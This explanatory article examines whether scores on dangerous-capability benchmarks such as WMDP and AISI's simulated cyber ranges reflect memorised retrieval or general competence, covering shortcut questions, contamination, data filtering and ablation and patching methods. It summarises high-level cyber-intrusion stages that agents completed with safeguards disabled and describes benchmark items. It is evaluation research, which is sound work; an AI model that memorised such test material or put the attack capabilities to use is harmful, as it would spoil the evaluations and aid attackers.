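# Testing by ablation whether dangerous-capability scores reflect narrow retrieval or general competence

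## Dangerous-capability benchmarks and the rival explanations of a high score

A dangerous-capability benchmark is a scored test of knowledge or skill that could help someone cause serious harm, for example through a biological, chemical or cyber attack. AI developers and government institutes run these tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. The result is usually a percentage of correct answers or a count of completed steps, and it does not show how the model achieved it.

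A model can reach a correct answer by copying it from the prompt, recalling a fact from training, or working it out. Success by copying or recall is weak evidence that the model could solve a new problem whose answer nobody has written down. Ablation is one way to find out how the model got its answer. A researcher disables one part of the model by replacing that part's output with zero, an average or an unrelated value, then reruns the test to see what got worse. Most published ablation experiments use small models with downloadable weights and harmless tasks. Only a few involve tests of hazardous knowledge or cyber attack, so it matters which model and task a finding comes from.

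### What developers use the scores for

Developers cannot let someone try to build a weapon with a model's help, so they use benchmarks to estimate whether the model would help. Some developers base their safeguards on the results. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied its "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) protections, which are for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it did this because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model was that dangerous, though it had not established that it was.

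In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed what eight AI companies had published about their tests for biological risk. Automatically graded, closed-ended questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg found nothing published on the subject by four of the companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek). At least in mid-2025, much of the public evidence about whether a model was safe to release therefore consisted of scores on closed-ended questions.

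### Closed books, supplied documents and simulated networks

The best-known public test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues released in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants first described how an attacker might carry out each kind of attack, then wrote questions on knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of the truly sensitive material. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team removed any they flagged as too sensitive to publish.

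The format is closed-book, so the model gets no documents or tools. In Li and colleagues' set-up, the prompt consists of a line naming the subject, the question, four options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:". The evaluator counts the letter the model rates most likely to come next as its answer. The model writes no explanation, so any reasoning has to happen within one pass through the network. Guessing gives 25%. On a larger version of the set, with 4,157 questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 81.6% in biology, 59.7% in chemistry and 51.8% in cybersecurity. Zephyr-7B, a small model with public weights, scored 65.5%, 44.2% and 42.9%.

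In other tests, the model answers questions about material it is given. In ProtocolQA, part of a biology benchmark by the research organisation FutureHouse, the model must spot an error planted in a published laboratory protocol. WMDP uses both this format and the closed-book one. Many of its cybersecurity questions require the model to read program code or a captured network packet; in the 4,157-question version, three categories of this kind supplied 1,090 of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions. WMDP's biology and cybersecurity scores therefore measure rather different activities.

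The most demanding format is the long agent task, in which the model issues commands to a computer, reads the output and decides what to do next. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" for such a task. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the network as having four subnets and roughly 20 machines. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent has to scout the network, exploit weaknesses, steal credentials, move between machines and reverse-engineer software to extract sensitive data from a protected internal database. The steps are grouped into nine milestones, so a failed run still earns a partial score. A run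 may use up to 100 million tokens (word-sized pieces of text), and software condenses the earlier history when it grows too long.

Results on this range improved quickly during 2026. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model was the first to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. By July, GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, was getting about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from seven months earlier. That last result may matter most for ablation, because outside researchers can only ablate a model whose weights they have. In all these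 runs, the network had no active defenders and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

### Four routes to one answer

Take an invented and harmless question:

*A walker boils water in a hut 3,000 metres above sea level. At roughly what temperature does it boil? A. 80 °C. B. 90 °C, because the air pressure is lower up there. C. 100 °C. D. 110 °C.*

The right answer is B, and a model could get to it in at least four ways.

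The model could copy the answer from the prompt. Suppose the evaluator has supplied a page from the hut's guest book on which someone has written that the kettle boils at 90 °C. The model needs only to find that number and match it to an option. If the number on the page had been 80 °C, the same procedure would have produced option A.

The model could recall stored knowledge, meaning information its weights retain from training. Tables of water's boiling point by altitude are common on the internet, so the model may have memorized the entry for 3,000 metres as a single fact.

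A model could exploit the wording. Option B is the only one that gives a reason, and test-writers tend to take more care over the correct option than the wrong ones. A model that has learned this pattern can choose B without reading about the hut. An item that models answer correctly from the options alone is a shortcut question, and WMDP contains some.

Or it could compute the answer. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level, and the boiling point falls by about one degree for every 300 metres of altitude. At 3,000 metres, it is therefore about ten degrees lower, or about 90 °C.

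Suppose the hut is now at 2,100 metres and the options are rewritten so that none carries a reason, but the old guest book stays in the prompt. The copying model still answers 90 °C. The model that looked for the option with a reason no longer has that cue. The recalling model succeeds only if it happens to have stored the entry for 2,100 metres too. The computing model subtracts seven degrees and answers 93 °C. General competence is the computing model's ability to solve new problems of the same kind, including ones whose answer is neither in the prompt nor stored in the weights as a single item. Narrow retrieval is copying the answer or recalling one stored item, with no further computation that would work on a new problem. Exploiting the wording is neither, and it inflates a score without drawing on the subject.

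The model that computed its answer also had to recall the boiling point at sea level and the rate at which it falls with altitude. So evidence that a model used stored knowledge doesn't rule out competence, which depends on whether the model did anything further with that knowledge. A benchmark score can also have more than one explanation. A model that gets 80% of 1,273 questions right may have recalled some answers, guessed others from the phrasing and worked out the rest.

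The format of a test narrows down the possibilities, though less than one might hope.

| Format | Copying from the prompt | Recall of stored knowledge | Exploiting the wording | Computation that would work on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book multiple choice (most of WMDP) | Not the fact, but the option's text and letter are there to copy | Possible, and the route the format invites | Possible | Possible, within one pass if the evaluator reads only the letter |
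| Questions with documents (ProtocolQA, WMDP's code and packet questions) | Possible whenever the document contains the answer | Possible if the model met the document in training | Possible where there are options | Possible |
| Long agent tasks (The Last Ones) | Possible at many steps, because tool output contains passwords, addresses and file names | Possible for known weaknesses and tools | No options to exploit, though the instructions may give hints | Possible, and hard to do without over a whole run |

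The first cell of the table matters for ablation. A closed-book question about the hut contains no guest book, but the letter B is still in the prompt, and the model has to select it and move it to the output. If a researcher disables the parts of the model that do this, the score may well collapse, wherever the knowledge came from. A careless reader could take that collapse as proof that the model had been copying its answers.

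ProtocolQA, which appears to test careful reading, can mislead in the opposite direction because its protocols are public. A model that has memorized the original protocol could find the planted error by comparing the two versions, without understanding why the step matters.

In agent tasks, copying is part of doing the job well. A model that has stolen a password must enter it exactly, as a human intruder would. Copying the password is narrow retrieval, but deciding to look for one on that machine at that moment may not be, and the step count does not separate the two. Similarly, AISI notes that when a model stalls on the range, its trajectory alone does not show whether it lacked the cyber skill for that step or the ability to keep a long plan going. According to *CyScenarioBench*, from the security firm Irregular, models commonly do well on single tasks such as writing code or analysing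 a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in sequence or recover from their own mistakes.

Outward behaviour can sometimes make pure retrieval implausible. The designers of The Last Ones deliberately placed its weaknesses in an order that leads to the goal, an arrangement that may be familiar to a model that has read many solutions to training exercises. AISI's harder range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their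 own tools.

That is hard to describe as looking up an answer, but the evidence has limits. A misconfigured router on the range gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and no security team was watching. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently exploit serious weaknesses in a variety of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Readers also cannot tell from a record of commands whether the model devised a technique or remembered and adapted one. Distinguishing the two would take an experiment on the model's internals.

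### What a high score supports

Li and colleagues, who built the WMDP benchmark, argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with an attack. A model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. The questions test knowledge, which is necessary for that kind of help but not sufficient.

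They also concede that a model that has memorised a biological concept may answer a given question as well as one that understands the concept. They expect the problem to be worst in biology, since many of those questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the training data. One remedy they suggest is to write questions from papers published after a model's training ended. For policy, they propose only that a score above some threshold could flag a model for fuller testing, for instance by biosecurity experts who try to get harmful help from it.

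Li and colleagues checked whether scores on the public questions track more sensitive knowledge. They held back 122 biology questions judged too hazardous to release and found that Zephyr-7B and a larger open model, Yi-34B, scored about the same on these as on the public ones. This is decent evidence that WMDP-Bio is a fair proxy for more hazardous knowledge. It does little to show which of the four routes produced a high score, because the private questions have the same format and a model could recall or guess those answers too.

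The reassurance from a low score also deserves some caution. WMDP is a fixed set of questions while threats change, and Li and colleagues warn that relying on it alone could give a false sense of safety. They also note that a model may hold more knowledge than its answers reveal. A model with a search tool can fetch facts that its weights do not contain, so a low closed-book score is weaker evidence about an agent than about the model alone.

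Ho and Berg reach a similar view from outside. They consider poor performance on the published biology benchmarks a good sign, but strong performance "highly ambiguous". They think WMDP's questions often resemble those in a science quiz. They also doubt that ProtocolQA's artificial errors resemble real ones, and point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. They put more weight on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting problems from laboratory practice that its writers intended to be impossible to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. By mid-2025, models had come close to the maximum score on most of the other public biology tests, often outscoring human experts.

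They conclude that the existing evaluations are not strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but do not rule it out, so they think Anthropic was largely justified in its ASL-3 decision. Their doubts are partly about things no written test covers, such as manual skill at the bench and access to a laboratory.

Ablation can provide evidence about whether a model answered by retrieval or by a computation that would carry over to new problems. Finding out whether a person could then act on the answer in a laboratory requires a different kind of study.

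### The parts of a model that an experiment can remove

In the hut example, all four routes lead to the answer B, so the answer alone doesn't show which route produced it. We need a few terms to describe experiments that investigate which route produced an answer.

Current language models are almost all transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each of these reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream. If $x_\ell$ is the residual stream at some position as it enters layer $\ell$, then

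$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \sum_h a_{\ell,h} + m_\ell$$

where $a_{\ell,h}$ is the output of attention head $h$ and $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP, which in most models reads the stream after the heads have added to it. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can set a single $a_{\ell,h}$ to zero and let the rest of the model run on. This is ablation in its simplest form.

An attention head moves information between positions. It gives each earlier position a weight and brings a weighted mixture of the information there to the current position. An MLP processes each position separately, so a model can copy information from its prompt only through attention heads.

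After the last layer the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and a higher logit means a more likely next token. To turn the logits $z$ into probabilities, the model exponentiates them and divides by the total, so the log-probability of token $i$ is

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more confident the model is.

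Suppose the logits of A, B, C and D for the hut question are 1, 3, 2 and 0. Among these four tokens, B has a probability of about 64%, or a log-probability of −0.44. If an ablation lowers B's logit to 2.1 and leaves the others unchanged, B's probability drops to about 42% and its log-probability to −0.86. B is still the most probable of the four letters, so the benchmark still marks the question correct.

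## How much of a score the wording of the questions can explain

Exploiting the wording is the easiest of the four routes to test for, because the test doesn't require access to the model's internals. An evaluator alters the questions, reruns the benchmark and compares the scores, which can be done with closed models too.

It makes sense to run these tests before any ablation. Suppose a researcher finds an attention head whose removal lowers a model's score on WMDP's biology questions by ten points. If the correct option is often the longest, that head may only help the model pick out long options. The ten-point drop would then be accurate, but it would reflect how test-writers word the options and would not be evidence about hazardous knowledge.

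### Hiding the question

In the options-only test, the evaluator deletes the question from each item and keeps the four options and the word "Answer:". For the hut question, the prompt would contain three bare temperatures and one with a reason attached. The evaluator scores the answers in the usual way and compares the accuracy with the 25% expected from random guessing. A score well above 25% means that the options contain clues about which one is correct.

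That produces one figure for the whole benchmark. Labelling individual items takes several models, because a single model gets a quarter of the items right by luck. Three models guessing blindly and independently would all pick the right option on one item in 64.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran the test on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions with three open models. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. All three answered the same 405 questions (31.81%) correctly, and the team classed these as shortcut questions. The other 868 make up the WMDP-Bio Robust subset.

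Random guessing would have produced about 20 shortcut questions. Three models with the accuracies above would have produced about 180 if their correct answers had been independent, so the models evidently relied on the same features of the same questions. Option length is one such feature, and always choosing the longest option scores 46%.

The models might instead have memorized the items, which have been public since March 2024. O'Brien and colleagues therefore included Llama 3.3, which has a reported knowledge cut-off of December 2023. It had the highest score of the three models.

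The "robust" label is relative, though, because a question stays in the robust set if even one of the three models misses it. The published figures imply that Llama 3.3 gets about a third of the robust questions right without seeing them.

### Correcting for guessing

If a model knows the answers to a fraction $K$ of the questions and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, its accuracy is

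$$p = K + \frac{1-K}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad K = \frac{p - 0.25}{0.75}$$

An accuracy of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60.

The formula treats every correct answer beyond those expected by chance as knowledge, so shortcut questions inflate its estimate. In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 questions, 300 are shortcuts, which is close to the proportion in WMDP's biology set. A model with no knowledge of biology that uses the cues perfectly would get those 300 right, plus 175 of the other 700 by chance. Its accuracy would be 47.5%, and the formula would estimate its knowledge at 30% of the answers.

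A model that scores 70% on the same benchmark and gets all 300 shortcut questions right from their wording has answered 400 of the other 700 correctly, or 57.1%. Corrected for guessing, that is 0.43, well below the 0.60 calculated from the overall score. This is close to a worst case, because a real model will also know the answers to some of the shortcut questions. It is safer to apply the correction only to the robust questions.

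### Models that never read the relevant documents

O'Brien and colleagues wanted questions without shortcuts in their wording because they were testing whether a model would lack hazardous knowledge if its developers removed the relevant text before training. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one of them on ordinary web and academic text. For the others, they first removed documents likely to contain the kind of biology that WMDP covers.

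The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. This cut 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. The weak filter worked the same way in the main stage. In the final stage, it used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents and kept many of them, so it removed only 4.96%.

They also made a fill-in version of the benchmark, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The evaluator puts each option after the question in turn and computes

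$$s_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{t=1}^{n_k} \log p(a_{k,t} \mid q, a_{k,1}, \ldots, a_{k,t-1})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a_{k,t}$ is token $t$ of option $k$, and $n_k$ is the option's length. The option with the highest $s_k$ counts as the model's answer. Dividing by length compensates for the lower totals that longer options accumulate. Random guessing would still score 25%. The team left out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "both A and C" among the answers, and kept 1,076.

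| Model | All questions | Shortcut (405) | Robust (868) | Fill-in (1,076) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, 6.9B | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% | 36.34% |
| Weak filter, 6.9B | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% | about chance |
| Strong filter, 6.9B | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% | about chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 89.14% | 64.63% | 46.28% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.04% | 79.51% | 52.42% | 36.15% |

(The strong filter's overall score should be about 39.3% if its scores on the two subsets are right. The discrepancy is too small to matter here.)

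Every model scores lower on the robust questions than on the full set. Llama 3.1 8B's score, corrected for guessing, falls from 0.63 on all questions to 0.53 on the robust ones and 0.28 on the fill-in ones. Lost shortcuts don't explain all of the drop from 0.53 to 0.28, because a model that cannot see the options also cannot rule out wrong answers, which is a legitimate use of knowledge.

The filtered models are more informative because filtering removed the unfiltered model's entire lead over chance on fill-in questions but barely changed general ability. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, the unfiltered model scored 45.70% and the weakly filtered one 44.74%. The fill-in score therefore depended on a specific body of text, and general skill at answering questions could not make up for its absence.

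A filtered model might also do worse because the filter removed examples of multiple-choice questions. To check, the team trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training data. Both gained about two points on the robust questions and remained roughly ten points apart, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap.

On robust multiple-choice questions, both filtered models still scored about nine points above chance. Some of this may come from ordinary biology knowledge and some from cues that the options-only test missed. Two side results support the second explanation. When O'Brien and colleagues perturbed the models' internal activations to raise accuracy, it worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but not on fill-in ones. When they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, scores often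 went up, although false text should not teach correct facts. They suspect that in both cases the models had become better at the multiple-choice format, but they did not test this directly.

Filtering removed knowledge the models had stored, but they could still use information in the prompt. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well on these when the prompt included the abstract. This is weak evidence of competence. The team told Claude to write questions that a non-expert with the abstract would find trivial, so a model could often have answered just by finding the right sentence.

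### When the options reveal the question

In the table, strong filtering lowered scores by 24 points on shortcut questions but only about nine on robust ones, which is odd. If the unfiltered model had answered the shortcut questions purely from their wording, its score on them should hardly have depended on which biology papers it was trained on.

A likely explanation is that models answer some shortcut questions using knowledge of the subject rather than cues in the wording. Suppose the four options are "Ice sinks in water", "Ice is denser than water", "Ice conducts electricity like copper" and "Ice floats on water". A model with some knowledge of physics will pass the options-only test by choosing the last option, because it is the only true statement.

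*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) checks for a closely related problem, questions that can be answered through shortcuts in the answer options. Three strong models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) answer from the options alone and then try to reconstruct the missing question. An item counts as having a shortcut only if the majority answer is right and the reconstructed question means something different from the real one. The second condition is needed because a model that has worked out the question has more or less answered it as intended.

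The adjustment can be very large. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, options-only accuracy was 83%, but only 6% of items had a shortcut in this stricter sense. The audit's 12 benchmarks did not include WMDP, so that ratio can't be assumed to hold there. Still, some of WMDP's 405 shortcut questions would probably pass the stricter check. The check is also imperfect, since the GPT-5 judge that compared real and reconstructed questions agreed with human annotators about 82% of the time.

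Sorting items by the options-only test therefore keeps most of the guessable ones out of the ablation experiment, but it also discards some on which the model was using its knowledge.

### Questions that are already online

Contamination is the presence of test items in a model's training data. A contaminated model may recall that the answer to a particular question is B, which is a very narrow form of retrieval.

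Developers rarely publish their training data, so Balepur and colleagues use the web as a stand-in. Their tool searches for a question together with its correct answer, and a language model checks whether the item appears on the pages found. A page that contains only the underlying fact does not count. The model's verdicts matched those of human annotators 71% of the time. It missed many contaminated items, but 86% of those it flagged were online.

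On MMLU, the tool flagged 45% of the sampled questions. Ten models averaged 85% on those and 75% on the rest. Across all 12 benchmarks, they averaged 81% on flagged questions and 76% on the rest. On TruthfulQA, however, where the tool flagged 47% of items, the models did slightly worse on the flagged ones. The comparison is not an experiment, and exam questions that many study sites copy may also be easier than the others, which could explain some of the gap. Removing the flagged items left the ranking of the ten models unchanged.

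The options-only test flags a contaminated item only when the model recognizes the memorized item from its four options, and even then the evaluator will mistake it for a shortcut question. If the model needs to see the question to recall the memorized letter, it will fail the test, and the evaluator will wrongly classify the item as robust.

### Guessable cybersecurity questions

The evidence for WMDP's cybersecurity questions is much thinner. Sondej and Yang came across it while testing a method for removing chosen facts from a model (*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, 2025). They removed a set of cybersecurity facts from Llama 3.1 8B, then retrained the model on other facts from the same field. Accuracy rose on some questions about the removed facts, even though the retraining had not covered them.

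Sondej and Yang wondered whether the answers to those questions could be guessed. They gave Claude Opus 4.1 the questions, along with how far accuracy on each had recovered, and asked it for patterns without suggesting any. According to its response, the correct answers to the questions where accuracy recovered were often the most detailed. When Sondej and Yang then checked answer length, the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions where accuracy rose and in 14% of the other seven.

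That is 11 questions out of 21 against one out of seven. If length made no difference, a gap at least this wide in the same direction would still occur about 9% of the time, and the researchers counted only after a model had pointed them to the pattern. The questions were also a selected group, since skill-based questions and answers of 60 characters or more had already been excluded. The result is a good reason to run an options-only test on all 1,987 cybersecurity questions, but it can't be used to estimate how many of them are guessable.

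### Two questions at once

A different kind of test keeps the wording of the questions but makes the format harder. Ivanov and Volkov (2025), in *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, gave models two WMDP biology questions together and asked for both answers as a two-digit number. A model that knows both facts should lose little accuracy.

The size of the loss varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by 31.6% of its original value, GPT-4o's by 8.5% and Mistral Large's by 1.2%. (These are the relative falls, which two of the paper's charts appear to have swapped with the absolute ones.) Part of the loss came from the strange format. After fine-tuning on paired chemistry questions, GPT-4o mini's fall shrank to 23.7% and GPT-4o's to 5.3%. Showing the models four worked examples in the prompt made no significant difference.

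Ivanov and Volkov also added city names to the questions as extra wrong options, which anyone who knows biology could rule out. Going from four options to ten cut accuracy by 9–13% of its original value, and going to 26 cut it by 11–17%. These drops are too large to be explained by fewer lucky guesses. By the formula above, a model that scores 80% with four options knows about 73% of the answers. Even if it guessed evenly among all ten options on the rest, it would still score 76%, a relative fall of 5%.

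Ivanov and Volkov conclude that models' recall is brittle. The results fit at least as well with the view that a multiple-choice score depends partly on the ability to keep track of options and labels, separately from knowing the subject. An ablation that damages this ability would also lower the score. Pairing questions doesn't remove shortcuts either, because a cue in the options is still there when a second question appears beside it. All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Ivanov and Volkov expected reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, to do better, but did not test any.

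### Robust questions and stored facts

Suppose the hut question had four bare temperatures as its options. Their length would not help a model pick the answer, and a model that saw only the options would have to guess, so the question would count as robust. But a model that had memorized the boiling point for 3,000 metres could still answer both this question and the fill-in version by recalling that one fact.

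Filtering the training data would not separate recall from computation either. If a developer removed every page about altitude and boiling, the model that had stored the entry would fail. The model that computes the answer would also fail, because it learned the rate of one degree per 300 metres from the same pages.

Researchers disagree about which of these WMDP mostly measures. A comparison table in *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific safety risks, lists WMDP's limitation as testing only the recall of hazardous knowledge. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) says WMDP "probes higher-level reasoning rather than the retrieval of a memorized association". The paper offers this to explain why the choice of layer to intervene on mattered more for WMDP's cybersecurity questions in Zephyr-7B than for a benchmark of memorized facts, but other explanations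 are possible. The two papers may also be describing different kinds of question. *SciHazard*'s example is a chemistry question about a single numerical fact, while many of the cybersecurity items involve reading code, and either kind can pass the options-only test.

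## How ablation, activation patching and causal mediation work

A researcher with the model's weights can look for the difference between recall and computation by changing what one component does while the model is answering.

### An intervention on one head

Suppose we want to know what a single attention head, head 5 in layer 12, contributes to the answer about the hut.

The researcher first runs the model on the prompt without changing anything. In this clean run, the logits of A, B, C and D are 1, 3, 2 and 0, as before. The model answers B, whose log-probability among the four letters is −0.44.

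The second run uses the same prompt, and layers 1 to 11 compute exactly what they did the first time. In layer 12, a few lines of code intercept the output of head 5 and substitute another vector. The layer's other heads produce the same outputs as before, since they read the residual stream as it entered the layer. From here on, though, the stream differs from the clean run. The layer's MLP reads the changed stream, as do all the heads and MLPs in later layers, and each computes a new output. (The code must make the substitution before the layer mixes its heads' outputs together, which is easy to get wrong, as *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) shows.)

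Say B's logit now comes out at 1.5 and the other three stay put. C has the highest logit, so the model's answer changes from B to C, and B's log-probability falls to −1.25. The ablation effect is the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer:

$$\Delta(x) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x;\ a \leftarrow \tilde a)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the correct answer, $a$ the head's normal output and $\tilde a$ the vector that replaces it. In the example, $\Delta$ is −0.44 − (−1.25) = 0.81. $\Delta$ is positive when the head was helping and negative when the model does better without it. For a whole benchmark, researchers average $\Delta$ over the questions.

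This figure is the total effect of the substitution. It includes both the loss of head 5's direct contribution to the logits and the response of later components to the changed residual stream. That response can make the effect look smaller than the head's normal contribution, because other heads sometimes compensate for part of the loss (self-repair).

### What goes in the head's place

The value of $\tilde a$ is up to the researcher, and there are three common choices:

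$$\tilde a_{\text{zero}} = 0, \qquad \tilde a_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a(x_i), \qquad \tilde a_{\text{resample}} = a(x')$$

The prompts $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ come from a reference dataset, and $x'$ is one prompt drawn from it at random. With resample ablation, the researcher normally repeats the experiment with several draws of $x'$ and averages the results.

Zero, mean and resample ablation differ in what they put in place of a head's output. Suppose head 5 writes a number along one direction of the residual stream, and the number ranges from 4 to 6 depending on the altitude of the hut in the question, with an average of 5. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into a reference mean and a part that varies with the prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation keeps the mean of 5 and removes the variation,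 so later layers still get a typical value but no information from the head about this hut's altitude. Resample ablation replaces the information about this hut's altitude with information about another hut's.

Zero is the riskiest of the three values in this example. During training, the later layers always received a number between 4 and 6, and they may rely on getting one in that range. Zero puts the stream in a state that no training text produced. If the model then fails, the cause could be the unfamiliar input rather than the missing altitude. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value because nothing about a head makes zero its neutral state.

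The mean has a similar problem if the head's outputs are far apart. A head that writes +3 on half the prompts and −3 on the other half has a mean of 0, which it never produces. A resampled output is always one the head produces, but it may be inconsistent with the rest of the prompt or push the model towards the answer to a different question.

The choice of reference dataset also affects the result. Suppose a head produces the same output on every multiple-choice question, perhaps helping to make the model's next token a letter. If the reference prompts are all multiple-choice questions, mean ablation replaces the head's output with an identical one, and the score doesn't change. Zero ablation of the same head could sharply lower the score on a hazardous-knowledge test without removing any hazardous knowledge.

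### Swapping outputs between two prompts

In activation patching, the researcher replaces a component's activation with the one it produces on a second prompt, chosen to differ from the first in one respect. The experiment shows which components carry that difference.

In the version of the hut question that includes a page from the guest book, the clean prompt gives the kettle's boiling temperature as 90 °C. The altered prompt gives it as 80 °C, and every other token is the same. We measure the logit difference, here B's logit minus A's. Suppose it is 4.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the altered one. Changing the number then lowers the difference by 3.5. B's logit is still slightly higher than A's on the altered prompt, perhaps because of stored knowledge or the wording of the options.

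There are two ways to swap a head's output between these runs. The researcher can run the altered prompt and restore the head's clean output, which is known as denoising. Or the researcher can run the clean prompt and insert the head's altered output, which is known as noising. With the two unmodified runs, that makes four logit differences:

| | Head's output from the clean run | Head's output from the altered run |
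|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Altered prompt | 2.6 | 0.5 |

Restoring the clean output (denoising) raises the logit difference from 0.5 to 2.6, which is 60% of the possible 3.5 increase. Inserting the altered output (noising) lowers it from 4.0 to 3.0, or 29% of the same range. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that denoising shows which outputs are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising shows which are necessary to keep it.

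The two figures differ because the head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Suppose a second head also reads the number on the page. In the altered run, the second head carries 80, so restoring the first head makes a large difference by supplying the missing information. In the clean run, the second head still carries 90 when the first one loses it, which limits the damage. Neither 60% nor 29% is therefore the head's true share of the work.

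Noising can instead give the larger figure when a later MLP needs the outputs of two heads together. Restoring only one of them in the altered run has little effect, but corrupting either one in the clean run breaks the answer.

Patching cannot detect the effect of components that respond only to what the two prompts have in common. Both versions of the hut question have the same options and format, so a head that only handles the format has the same output in both runs, and swapping that output changes nothing. This is useful for studying how the model copies from the guest book. To study how it uses the altitude, the researcher would have to keep the guest book the same and change 3,000 metres to 2,100.

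### Total, direct and indirect effects

The theory behind patching comes from work on causation in medicine and law. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), the computer scientist Judea Pearl described a drug that gives some patients a headache, for which they take aspirin. The aspirin may itself affect the disease, so the drug may act on the disease both directly and through the aspirin. The aspirin is a mediator, a variable on a path from cause to outcome.

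A researcher can measure the drug's direct effect by holding the patient's aspirin dose fixed. But holding a variable fixed can't switch off the direct effect, so indirect effects had no general definition before Pearl's paper. Pearl defined them by withholding the drug and asking what would happen if the patient took as much aspirin as they would have on the drug. Any change must then come from the aspirin.

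Let $x$ be the clean prompt, $x^*$ the altered one and $M$ the output of the head, and write $Y(x, M(x^*))$ for the logit difference when the model runs on $x$ with the head's output from $x^*$. Pearl's definitions, applied to the hut, give

$$\text{TE} = Y(x) - Y(x^*) = 4.0 - 0.5 = 3.5$$

$$\text{NDE} = Y(x, M(x^*)) - Y(x^*) = 3.0 - 0.5 = 2.5$$

$$\text{NIE} = Y(x^*, M(x)) - Y(x^*) = 2.6 - 0.5 = 2.1$$

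for the total effect, the natural direct effect and the natural indirect effect. In a linear system the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Here they come to 4.6, which is 1.1 too much. Pearl proved a relation that does hold in general, between the indirect effect of a change and the direct effect of the reverse change:

$$\text{TE}(x, x^*) = \text{NIE}(x, x^*) - \text{NDE}(x^*, x)$$

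For the hut, going from clean to altered while the head keeps its clean output has a direct effect of 2.6 − 4.0 = −1.4, and 2.1 − (−1.4) = 3.5.

These quantities are hard to measure in patients because researchers would have to test the same person both with and without the drug. They are easier to measure in a language model, where researchers can rerun the same sentence under any intervention they choose. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied Pearl's definitions to GPT-2, treating its neurons and attention heads as mediators.

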